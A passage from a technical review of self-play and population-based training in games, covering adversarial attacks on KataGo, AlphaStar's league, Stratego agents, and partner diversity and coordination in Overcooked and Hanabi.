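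One failed experiment supports this account. The researchers started an adversary from KataGo's own weights, instead of from a random network or an earlier adversary, and rewarded it for beating the frozen original. Its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, though other adversaries had clearly improved by then. This was a single attempt, and the win rate might have risen later, but the result suggests that a strong copy has trouble finding the weakness even when that is its only task.

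Independent evidence also indicates that AlphaZero's self-play explores narrowly. Every game begins from the empty board, and the program picks moves at random only near the start, so many games end before they reach unusual late positions. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, confirmed this by comparing AlphaZero with their own variant, Go-Exploit. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) describes Go-Exploit as starting some games from the opening position and the others from a stored position, taken from earlier games or searches. Go-Exploit learned more efficiently than AlphaZero, but that result concerns learning speed, not resistance to attack. KataGo's normal training also already includes handicap games and games that branch off from earlier ones, which vary the positions but keep the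 same network on both sides.

The defences suggest that KataGo's weakness comes partly from how the network generalises from its examples, and not only from having met too few rings. The ninth-round defender played many games against cyclic attackers and still failed when the stones inside the ring had a new arrangement. Amateurs can handle all of these cases after a brief explanation. Tseng and colleagues allow for a problem with generalisation when they write that the shared weakness may come from AlphaZero-style training or from deep learning more generally.

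An experiment with networks that never trained by self-play makes the second possibility more plausible. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two small networks on a million games between strong human players. Each network then played the cyclic adversary 720 times, from 24 openings with the ring already in place. The attack succeeded against the convolutional network in 70.44% of games and against the other, a hybrid with convolutional and transformer layers, in 23.91%.

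The players in those human games differed in style and judgement, so a lack of varied opponents cannot explain the convolutional network's failures, though it might explain KataGo's. Rings are probably rare in human games as well, because good players do not let them become disastrous. Variety among players may therefore help only if it produces the positions that a network needs to learn. However, the comparison is indirect because these networks were much smaller than KataGo's, the openings meant that the adversary did not have to build a ring itself, and Ju and colleagues did not test a matching network trained by self-play on the full board.

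The same paper shows that architecture still matters. A *ladder* is a chase in which a group flees diagonally across the board, and its fate may depend on a stone at the far side. Ju and colleagues collected more than 1.6 million ladders from the human games. They then added a small output to each trained network to predict whether the fleeing group would escape. The convolutional network was right 59.15% of the time and the hybrid 80.01%. Since the convolutional network had plenty of examples, its lower accuracy suggests that it has difficulty combining information across the board. That difficulty could also make rings harder to judge, though it may not be the only reason for the mistake.

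The network may also fail because the collapse lies too many moves ahead for it to detect. A commenter on *Beyond the Board: Exploring AI Robustness through Go*, a forum post about the defences, suggests this explanation for the gift attack and for the attack that won 81% of games against the ninth-round defender. The commenter had previously suspected convolution but dropped that idea after the transformer result. The explanation fits the second attack well, because that attack almost stopped working when the defender searched eight times as much. It fits the original cyclic attack less well, because that attack still won 72% of games at ten million visits.

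The evidence rules out convolution as the sole cause but does not establish that self-play is responsible. A direct test would train two Go programs with the same network and computing power, one against its own copies and the other against a varied population, and then train fresh attackers against both. Tseng and colleagues recommend trying populations, among other methods, but none of their three defences used one. The computing power required is an obstacle. Czempin and Gleave's largest Laser Tag population needed 81 times as much as self-play. If the same ratio held for Go, a program like the KataGo of May 2024 would need more than three million GPU-days.

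## StarCraft II: cycling strategies and a league of opponents

In the video game StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings, and each sees only part of the map. DeepMind's program AlphaStar trained against the kind of varied population that the Go defences lacked. This league grew to almost 900 saved players, including many whose only purpose was to expose weaknesses in the others. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) attributes the need for such a league to the game's many cycles, in which strategy A beats B and B beats C, but A loses to C.

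Strategies that form such cycles are *non-transitive*. Zhang and colleagues point out that the strategies in a transitive game can be ranked in order. A new version that beats the last one therefore beats every version before it, so the current copy is a good enough opponent. In a non-transitive game, the new version may only have moved one step round a cycle.

### Answering the latest copy or the average

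Suppose the first version of an agent always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors, and each later version learns an exact best response to the one before it. The second version plays paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. Each new version always beats its predecessor, but the hundredth plays rock, as the first did.

*Fictitious play*, a method from 1951, changes only the opponent: each new version answers the average of all earlier versions. The second version still plays paper. The third faces an opponent that plays rock half the time and paper half the time. Paper wins half of these games and draws the rest, while scissors wins half and loses half, so the third version plays paper again. Against one rock and two papers, paper and scissors do equally well. If the learner switches moves whenever there is a tie, the next three versions play scissors, the three after that play rock,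 then three play paper, and so on. The moves keep rotating, but each new version changes the average less:

| Versions so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.11 |
| 18 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 0.06 |
| 99 | 34 | 32 | 33 | 0.01 |

Only the average over all saved versions approaches playing each move one third of the time. The latest version still plays a single move, so an opponent that knows the move wins every game. To play the average strategy, a developer has to draw a saved version at random for each game or train another network to imitate the mixture. Vinyals and colleagues also found that playing all past versions equally often wastes many games on opponents that the learner already beats almost every time.

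### Building a population one best response at a time

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the equal weights with a calculation. Their algorithm, *policy-space response oracles*, treats the choice of a policy as a game in its own right:

1. Start with a small population, such as a single policy that moves at random.
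2. Play the policies against one another and enter the average results in a payoff table.
3. Use the table to compute a mixture over the population, for example an equilibrium of the small game that the table describes.
4. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning against fixed opponents drawn from this mixture.
5. Add the new policy to the population and return to step 2.

In rock-paper-scissors, a population that starts with rock adds paper, which beats it. The equilibrium between those two moves is to always play paper, so the population next adds scissors, the best response to paper. With all three moves, the equilibrium is to play each one third of the time. No strategy beats that mix on average, so the search ends after three policies.

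Several older methods differ from this one only in step 3. Putting all the weight on the newest policy produces the endless cycle, and equal weights produce fictitious play. Taking the weights from the equilibrium gives the *double oracle* method, which always finds an equilibrium of a finite two-player game if every best response is exact. In the worst case, it has to add every possible strategy first, as it did in rock-paper-scissors.

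Lanctot and colleagues identify another problem with the equilibrium mixture. A policy trained only against it never encounters behaviour outside the equilibrium, and so may not learn how to respond to it. They therefore give every policy in the population some minimum weight. Each new policy may also have to relearn the basics of the game, so they developed a faster version that trains a fixed number of policies in parallel.

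### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar's league also grows by adding policies, but it chooses opponents by simple rules instead of computing an equilibrium. Twelve agents learned at the same time for 44 days, and the system regularly added frozen copies of them as new players. The game has three races with different units and buildings, and each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters.

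The main agents were the ones that DeepMind wanted to use in the end. According to Vinyals and colleagues, they played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against saved players of all kinds. The other 15% were against past main exploiters and old main agents that they could no longer beat. When a main agent played a saved player, its chance of meeting a particular one was proportional to

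(1 − x)^p,

where x is the main agent's win rate against that player and p is a positive number that sets how strongly the hardest opponents dominate. Take p = 2 and three saved players that the agent beats in 95%, 50% and 20% of games. It then plays them in 0.3%, 28% and 72% of these games. A rare strategy that beats the main agent therefore keeps coming back until it stops working, whereas in an equal mixture of hundreds of players it would hardly matter.

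Main exploiters trained only against main agents. They resemble the adversarial policies that beat KataGo, except that their targets could learn from losing. An exploiter that won fewer than 20% of its games played part of the time against older main agents. These were sampled in proportion to x(1 − x), where x is the exploiter's chance of winning, which favoured opponents of about its own strength. Once the exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the league saved a copy and reset it to its starting parameters to encourage it to find a different weakness.

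League exploiters trained against all the saved players and looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat. The league saved these exploiters by a similar rule, and each then had a 25% chance of being reset. An exploiter could be useful even if most opponents beat it easily.

The finished main agents ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's public servers and reached Grandmaster, the top division, with all three races. In the final test, each agent played 30 games under an anonymous account. Vinyals and colleagues note that this test does not directly measure how AlphaStar would do against someone who played it repeatedly to find a weakness.

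### Human games as a source of variety

Some StarCraft strategies are hard to discover through competition alone. Suppose an agent fights well with ground units. If it builds aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so training makes it less likely to build them again. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of well-chosen actions needed to use aircraft well.

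DeepMind therefore trained every network to imitate people first, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. These imitators already ranked above 84% of human players. Reinforcement learning then penalized the agents when their action probabilities moved away from the imitator's. Main agents also received descriptions of strategies from randomly chosen human games, such as the first 20 units and buildings, and sometimes got extra reward for following them. This kept many human strategies in use even when they were not currently winning.

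Vinyals and colleagues ran a smaller experiment, with one map and one race, to measure the effect of each use of human data. On their rating scale, a player that does nothing is rated 0, the game's "very easy" computer opponent 418, and its "elite" one 603.

| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitator | 1,020 |
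| The same, with a penalty for moving away from the imitator | 1,400 |
| The same, with strategies from human games as well | 1,540 |

Reinforcement learning added only 84 points when human data supplied just the starting point. The penalty added another 380, so human data seems to have helped mostly by preserving strategies that training would otherwise have dropped. In a possibly related result, agents with no limit on their actions per minute scored 1,392, compared with 1,540 for agents with the normal limit. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents refined their control of individual units at the expense of learning different strategies.

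### What older opponents and exploiters added

A second comparison varied the opponents but used only main agents. The last column shows the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions, equally often | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, mostly the hardest | 1,273 | 70% |
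| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current, half past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Training only against the current version produced a much higher rating than either kind of fictitious play, and mixing in past versions added just 21 points. But the agent trained without past versions forgot more. At a typical point in training, some older version beat it in more than half of their games.

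The exploiters made a larger difference. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. Vinyals and colleagues also had whole populations play each other, with each population using the mixture of players that was hardest to exploit. On this measure, main agents alone scored 6%, main agents with main exploiters scored 35%, and all three types together scored 62%.

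The ratings may somewhat overstate the league's strength, because the test opponents included 40 early players from the full AlphaStar league. The gain from exploiters was much smaller than the gain from human data, and every exploiter started from the agent trained to imitate humans. The experiment therefore does not show how much variety a league could produce without human games.

Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles in the league that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, so the main agents mostly improved without cycling through strategies.

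### How large a population a game needs

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Wojciech Czarnecki, who worked on AlphaStar, and colleagues including Gidel proposed a more general account of where cycles occur. They picture all the strategies in a game arranged by skill from bottom to top, with the width at each height representing how many strategies beat one another in cycles at that level. The bottom is narrow because few strategies lose to everything. The middle is wide because it contains many styles of play, each good against some styles and bad against others. The top is narrow again because the strongest players do well against nearly every style.

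In an idealised version of this picture, the strategies form layers, and every strategy in a layer beats every strategy in the layers below. If a population contains a whole layer and training finds a new strategy that beats every member, the new strategy must come from a higher layer. A strategy from a lower layer would lose to the members of that layer, and one from the same layer would already be in the population, so it would have to beat itself.

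By this argument, the population size needed depends on the agents' starting skill. A population that starts below the widest layer must be as large as that layer to be sure of getting past it. A population that starts higher up can be smaller, and where each layer holds one strategy, a single copy is enough. Agents can start higher up by imitating people or searching ahead. Czarnecki and colleagues therefore expect better starting policies to reduce the need for elaborate populations.

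"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, although the proof uses strange ones. Two players can use their early moves to send each other codes that identify their strategies. Both then consult the same table to see who should win, and the designated loser loses on purpose. There are enough possible codes to make a cycle of that length. Nobody trying to win would play like this, so the proof does not show that ordinary training would encounter such cycles.

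Experiments with more ordinary players give better evidence. For games such as tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 players per game by varying the search depth and random seed, and included some that tried to lose. Groups of strategies that beat one another in cycles were largest at middling skill. Simulated training repeatedly replaced the oldest member of a population with a new player that beat the population on average. Small populations kept cycling, but above a critical size nearly all runs reached the strongest player. However, the simulation always chose the weakest qualifying player, whereas real training may skip some skill levels.

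The pattern does not hold for every game. In the disc game, which was designed to be cyclic, no population was large enough to prevent cycling. In Blotto, where players divide troops among several battlefields, the number of strategies a player has to mix keeps growing with skill. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found many cycles in human chess at ratings of 1300 to 1700 and suggests that they may be one reason players get stuck there. But the smallest population that worked in its training simulations did not always match the size of the largest cycling group.

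KataGo's defeats contradict the strict version of the account, because the adversary that beat it loses to amateurs and so should belong to a much lower layer. Czarnecki and colleagues' experiments use a looser definition, which requires only that a stronger group does at least as well as a weaker group when both play their best mixtures. An individual weak player can still beat a strong one under this definition, so a narrow top does not guarantee that the strongest agents are safe from weak ones.

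### Strong agents without a league

If cycles are most common at middling skill, training against several opponents should help most before an agent becomes very strong. The Big 2 experiment found no such benefit, even though its agents trained for only 7 to 13 hours on a laptop. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* reports these win rates in four-player games, where an average player would win 25%:

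| Training opponents | Against random play | Against the weakest legal play | Against a rule-based program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current copies | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Earlier checkpoints | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| The rule-based program only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

Practice against current copies was the best preparation even for the rule-based program, better than practice against that program itself. The paper attributes this to a fixed opponent leading the game into the same few situations again and again. Each figure comes from 1,000 games after a single training run, so differences of two or three points between the first two rows could be due to chance. But current copies did better in all three tests, and with a second learning algorithm they led by more, 3.7 to 6.1 points.

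The Big 2 tests may have missed a weakness that appeared in AlphaStar. When Vinyals and colleagues measured AlphaStar's playing strength, training against the current version worked better than training against past versions there too, and the weakness appeared only in games against old versions. The Big 2 tests used three simple programs and did not measure forgetting or exploitability. Checkpoints from one run are also much less varied than a league with exploiters.

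The Generals.io agent is stronger evidence that a league is not always necessary, because it trained only against its current copy and became superhuman. Straka and colleagues asked whether opponents need to be chosen carefully, or whether well-tuned training against one copy is enough. An earlier agent for the same game, zero v3, learned from human games, received extra rewards for progress and trained in a population of three. The new agent used none of these and won 22 of 23 games against it, losing the other to a connection failure. The two agents also had different networks, so the result does not isolate the effect of the population. Rudolph and colleagues made a more controlled comparison with 7,000 training runs and found that more elaborate algorithms did no better than ordinary ones, but they used much smaller games.

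### Stratego and how to damp a cycle

Developers can also prevent cycling by changing how training updates the policy. The board game Stratego is a hard test of this approach. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the opponent's flag, and a piece reveals its rank only in battle. Good players have to bluff and vary their play, because a predictable player is easy to exploit.

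DeepMind's Stratego agent DeepNash used a method that Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrate on the game of matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, so at equilibrium both choose heads half the time. Ordinary learning can circle around this point for ever, because each player keeps adjusting to the other. The method prevents this in three steps:

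1. Choose a reference policy and subtract a penalty, η·log(π(a)/π_ref(a)), from the player's reward for action a. Here π(a) is the probability that the current policy gives to the action, π_ref(a) is the probability under the reference policy, and η sets the strength of the penalty. The opponent's reward rises by the same amount, so the game remains zero-sum.
2. Train both players until their policies settle. The penalty ensures that they settle at a single point, although this is not yet an equilibrium of the original game.
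3. Use the settled policies as the new reference and repeat.

In the example, both players start with a reference of 99.9% heads, and η is 0.2. The first round settles at 89.6% heads for the player who wants a match and 26.3% for the other. The same formula gives about 47% and 39% in the second round, and about 48% and 50% in the third.

DeepNash applied this idea to a deep network that trained by self-play, without a league or human games. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website and placed third in the site's rankings. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) write in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that this result overstated its strength. Most players had left Gravon by then, and the opponents did not know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9,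 including games against most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

Sokota and colleagues then built Ataraxos, the first superhuman Stratego program. It also learns from scratch by self-play, with a penalty that pulls its moves towards random play. The penalty starts strong and weakens during training, while the changes to the policy become smaller, which keeps the learning stable. When the researchers weakened the penalty too fast, the program improved rapidly at first but then became predictable, stopped learning and was often easy to exploit.

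Over three weeks, Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and use it again. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, whereas Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices.

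Copies still caused a problem when Ataraxos searched ahead. Before each move, it plays out possible continuations with its own network on both sides, and a penalty keeps its final choice close to what the network would have played without search. This search raised its rating from 2,095 to 2,218, but searching without the penalty lowered it to 1,733. The search had found moves that worked against the network's own play but failed against other opponents.

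Ataraxos therefore shows that an agent can reach superhuman strength without a league even in Stratego, where bluffing matters, but its remaining weaknesses are harder to judge. Niemeijer had 20 games to find one, far fewer than KataGo's adversary played in training. Training a similar adversary against Ataraxos would be a much harder test than a match against a champion.

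## Overcooked and Hanabi: teammates who learn private conventions

In a cooperative game, a move that surprises a partner can hurt both players, however skilled they are, whereas an odd move in a competitive game usually hurts the player who makes it.

In the earlier game, two players each choose A or B and score a point only if they match. Suppose a policy happens to choose A 51% of the time at the start of training. Its copy does too, so choosing A scores 0.51 on average and choosing B scores 0.49, and training makes A a little more likely. The gap widens until the policy always chooses A. A run with a different random start may end with a policy that always chooses B, and the two policies then never match.

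If a share s of all runs settles on A, two agents from separate runs match with probability

s² + (1 − s)².

When the runs split evenly, average cross-play is one half, the same as choosing at random. When nine runs in ten settle on A, it rises to 0.82, although no agent has become better at playing with a partner that chooses B. So a high cross-play score may mean that the agents can adapt to unfamiliar partners, or that separate runs learned the same convention.

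### Self-play in a shared kitchen

Carroll, Shah and colleagues looked for this problem in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and deliver it, which earns the team 20 points. The five kitchens pose different problems. In one, the cooks get in each other's way unless they go round a ring-shaped corridor in the same direction.

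A small example in the paper shows why cooperative games should be harder for self-play than Go or StarCraft. In a competitive game, an agent that plans for the human's best play expects 3 points and gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, the agent picks the branch that gives 8 points if both play well. If the human then makes a mistake, the agent gets 1, the lowest score in the game.

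The team recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and split the records in two. They used one half to train a model that imitates people, and the other half to train a second model to stand in for people in tests. Some agents then trained by self-play, some in a population of three, and some with the first human model as their partner. The self-play agents did very well with their own copies, but with the human stand-in they struggled to match even the imitation model. The agents trained in a population did no better, while those trained with the human model did clearly better than both groups.

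Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each with one type of agent. The agent trained on human data beat the other two in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the rest. The gap was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people worked out what the self-play agents were doing and adjusted to them. This result excludes 41 games that were broken or in which the person did not try to cooperate. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of statistical significance.

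In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited for soup from it while the human filled the bottom one. In the ring-shaped kitchen, it usually acted as if traffic would go only one way around, and it kept bumping into people until they gave way.

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their results. The human model behaves more randomly than a self-play agent, so training with it may help only by showing the learner more situations. They thought this unlikely, partly because the population had not helped, but suggested training a single agent on many different kitchens to test it.

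### Removing arbitrary choices in Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own. They work together to play the cards of each of five colours in order from one to five, for a maximum of 25 points, and three mistakes end the game. A player can use one of a limited number of hints to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. Hints can also carry extra meaning by convention. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play, a convention no human partner would guess.

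Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proposed a way to stop agents from learning such codes. They explain it with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. A match is worth 1 point on nine of the levers and 0.9 on the tenth. Self-play settles on one of the nine, because a policy and its copy can then score the full point. Two strangers can both single out the 0.9 lever, but nothing distinguishes the other nine from one another, so if both aim for the full point, they match only one time in nine and average 0.11.

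Other-Play finds this lever by changing what training maximises. Write J(p, q) for the average score of a team made up of policies p and q. Self-play looks for the policy p with the highest J(p, p). Other-Play looks for the policy with the highest average of

J(p, φ(p)),

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules of the game unchanged, such as swapping two levers that pay the same. A policy that always pulls the third lever now has a partner that pulls a random one of the nine, so it averages 0.11. A policy that pulls the 0.9 lever still scores 0.9, because no relabelling can move that lever. Other-Play only helps if the game offers such an option. In the game with A and B, every policy averages one half under relabelling.

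Hanabi's five colours are interchangeable. At the start of each training game, the program shuffles the colours separately for each player, so one player's red may be the other's blue. A code that gives "red" a special meaning then stops working, but a hint that only identifies the red cards still works. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents per method, with four network designs and three random starts for each design.

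| Training method | Score with own copy | Score with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with a card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Agents scored almost identically when playing with copies of themselves, so the problem could not be seen in those scores. The prediction task made agents guess whether each card was safe to play or discard, and Hu and colleagues think it helped by making them act on the literal meaning of hints. Some codes survived Other-Play. For example, one agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which still works after the colours are shuffled.

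Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, and the Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of 20 decks. The self-play agent had averaged 23.99 with its copy and 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random start. Its cross-play score therefore greatly overstated how well it would play with strangers.

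Other-Play also needs a list of the game's symmetries. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) instead learns relabellings that leave the scores of good self-play policies unchanged. Making policies ignore these relabellings improved cross-play in every group of Hanabi agents the paper tested. More fundamentally, Other-Play ignores labels and shared history by design, but people often use them to coordinate. For example, two people who have to choose between A and B might well both choose A.

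### Four ways to make partners differ

Other-Play is meant to keep agents from needing a convention. In most work on Overcooked, researchers instead train an agent with partners that follow many conventions, hoping it will recognise the one a stranger uses. They first build a population of partners and freeze it, then train a new agent, the *cooperator*, to score well with all of them. Hu and colleagues had trained a population in Hanabi and did not get good cross-play, so the method's success depends on how the partners come to differ.

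Fictitious Co-Play (2021) runs self-play several times from different random starts and keeps early, middle and late checkpoints of each run. Partners from different runs should follow different conventions, and partners from different stages of a run should differ in skill.

Maximum Entropy Population-based Training rewards a population of training partners for the randomness of its average behaviour. The reward grows when the partners favour different actions, but also when each partner acts more randomly.

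**Incompatible policies.** The CoMeDi method adds partners one at a time. It rewards each new policy p for scoring well with its own copy and badly with q, the existing partner that suits it best:

J(p, p) − 0.25·J(p, q) + M.

The last term, M, discourages deliberate failure. The new policy starts a game with q, and at a random moment a copy of the new policy replaces q. M is the score earned after the switch, so sabotaging the kitchen before the switch lowers M.

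Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PopGen* that two cooks can take different routes through a kitchen while both only carry onions. In their system, a language model writes descriptions of different ways to play, selects the best ones and turns each into a short program. A second model checks sample games to see whether the program behaves as described. If it does not, the language model tries again with feedback.

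The first three methods can miss strategies that people choose for reasons outside the game's reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup takes fewer moves than tomato soup, so every partner in a Fictitious Co-Play population learns to make onion soup. When a human who dislikes onions starts making tomato soup, the agent trained with these partners spoils it by adding onions.

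### When separate runs learn the same job

Teiletche and colleagues measured how varied self-play populations are. In one test game, two agents have to meet at any of four equally good landmarks. The researchers trained five groups of four agents from different random starts. On average, the agents in a group used 2.8 of the four landmarks, and in one group all four agents settled on the same one. Four random choices among four landmarks would cover 2.7 on average, so separate runs in this game were about as varied as random choices would be, although Teiletche and colleagues call the result collapse. More runs would probably have covered every landmark.

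In Overcooked, all 20 self-play agents learned the same job. They spent at least two thirds of their actions fetching onions and putting them in the pot, and they delivered practically no soup. More runs would not have helped much, and adding checkpoints did not help either, because they only did the same job less skilfully. A cooperator trained with these partners never has to carry an onion itself. When it was later paired with partners that only plate and serve soup, the team scored nothing.

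The table compares cooperators trained with each kind of population. Each cooperator played with four scripted partners that it had not encountered in training, and the worst-partner columns give its score with the partner it did worst with. The maximum score in the landmark game is 2.

| Training population | Overcooked, average | Overcooked, worst partner | Landmarks, worst partner |
|---|---|---|---|
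| Self-play runs | 63 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 41 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Reward for differing | 34 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Incompatible policies (CoMeDi) | 86 | 11 | 1.40 |
| Described strategies (PopGen) | 121 | 31 | 1.41 |

PopGen also had the best worst-partner scores in two other games. Its lead over CoMeDi is less certain than the averages suggest, because its worst-partner score in Overcooked varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 45, and CoMeDi did better with two of the four Overcooked partners. The self-play agents also played Overcooked poorly compared with those of Carroll and colleagues, so some of the advantage may come from training with competent partners, not only varied ones.

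Another experiment tested the effect of variety separately from competence. Every cooperator trained with eight partners, but the researchers changed how many distinct strategies those partners used. With one or two strategies, every cooperator failed completely with at least one new partner. The worst score rose to as much as 39 when there were three or more. Variety stopped growing after about four strategies, probably because Overcooked has only a few jobs to divide.

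No people took part in these tests, and people are less predictable than scripts. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, collected 225 recordings of 15 people playing Overcooked and found that their behaviour often did not fit any single planned strategy. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, did test CoMeDi with people. In the ring-shaped kitchen, 25 people played with four agents, and only CoMeDi beat the average score people reached with an expert human partner. The difference was barely significant.

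### Partners that fail on purpose

AlphaStar's league used exploiters to find weaknesses in its main agents. In a cooperative game, an agent with the same goal has an easier option, which is to ruin the game for both players. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, show this with a game in which both players receive the number in the table:

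| | Partner plays C | Partner plays D | Partner plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner plays A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Learner plays B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A partner trained to lower the learner's score always plays E. The learner then scores −1 whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn. Lauffer and colleagues therefore require the partner to be rational: its policy must be a best response to at least one policy the learner could have. E is never a best response, which leaves C and D. The learner's safest policy is now to play A and B equally often, which guarantees it an average score of 0.5.

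Methods that look for incompatible policies have a similar problem, which this second game shows:

| | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 0.9 | 1 |

The two sensible teams are A with C and B with F. Each scores 1, and players from different teams score 0 together. Subtracting 0.25 times the cross-play score leaves each team with a total of 1. But the teams A with D and B with E score 0.9 each and −1 when their players are mixed, so each team's total is 0.9 + 0.25 = 1.15. The method therefore ranks D above C, although D is worse than C whatever the other player does. CoMeDi's safeguard cannot help because the game ends after one move, leaving no time to switch partners.

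The same thing happened in Overcooked. In the smallest kitchen, CoMeDi agents scored 220 with their own copies but 2 with each other, because they stood in front of the dish dispenser to keep their partner from serving any soup. The gap in scores is therefore weaker evidence of different conventions than it appears.

Lauffer and colleagues' remedy, *rational policy gradient*, gives each agent a private training partner called a manipulator:

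1. The agent trains to raise the score that it shares with its manipulator, so it only ever learns to cooperate with someone.
2. The manipulator works out how the agent's next few learning steps will change its policy. It then adjusts its own play to steer those steps towards a chosen goal, such as making two agents incompatible.
3. After training, the researchers discard the manipulators and keep the agents.

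With this method, agents in the smallest kitchen scored 240 both with their copies and with each other. This kitchen apparently has almost no conflicting conventions unless someone sabotages the game. The method still found a weakness in one self-play agent, which expected both cooks to walk clockwise round the kitchen. It found a partner that cut the agent's score from 240 to about 5 by walking anticlockwise. However, only two of five attempts succeeded. The method also needs a lot of computing power and only approximates the rationality requirement.

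These experiments also confirm that cross-play between similar runs can be misleading. In one kitchen, Lauffer and colleagues trained two sets of self-play agents that differed in how strongly training encouraged random moves. Agents from the same set often worked well together, but agents from different sets were completely incompatible.

### Partners that can adapt

In most populations, each partner follows one convention, so the cooperator learns to follow whatever its partner does, even when the partner could do something better. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) add partners that can follow several conventions but not all. They first pair self-play agents with one another and group those that score similarly with the same partners, treating each group as a convention. They then train adaptive partners on random selections of these groups, and finally train the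 cooperator with both the single-convention and the adaptive partners.

The cooperator learned to test what its partner could do. In a twenty-round matching game where some matches paid more than others, it spent three to six rounds trying for a better match before it settled for the one its partner kept choosing. Most other agents settled after one to three. When every match had a different value, it scored 53 out of 100 with adaptive partners, compared with 24 for Fictitious Co-Play and 48 for CoMeDi. With partners that could not adapt, the extra testing lowered its score only slightly, and it scored 37, about the same as Fictitious Co-Play.

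The gap was wider in a simulated workshop where two agents choose tools to build an object. Sriraman and colleagues' agent scored 54 with adaptive partners, compared with 14 for Fictitious Co-Play. Agents that had only learned to follow often got stuck, each waiting for the other to commit. People also adapt, as they did to the self-play cooks, so an agent that can only follow may do worse with people than tests with fixed partners suggest.

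### Varying the kitchen instead of the partner

Jha and colleagues carried out a version of Carroll's suggestion in 2025. According to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), Jha's team trained a single agent by self-play across many computer-generated kitchens, and it worked well with people it had never met. The success of this method, *cross-environment cooperation*, suggests that a population of training partners is not always necessary. An agent that trains in one ring-shaped kitchen can memorise "go clockwise", but if the floor plan keeps changing, that habit is of little use and the agent has to watch where its partner is going.

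Some conventions survive training across many layouts. Zhang and colleagues had two agents try to stop at the same one of two goals, whose positions changed from game to game. An agent trained by self-play across many goal positions handled new positions well but did worse with a new partner. A rule such as "take the goal further north" would work wherever the goals are, so two copies could keep using it when the goals move. When both the partner and the positions were new, this agent scored about half as much as one that had also trained with a population of partners. In Overcooked, too, agents trained across many kitchens disagreed in some situations about where to take an onion.

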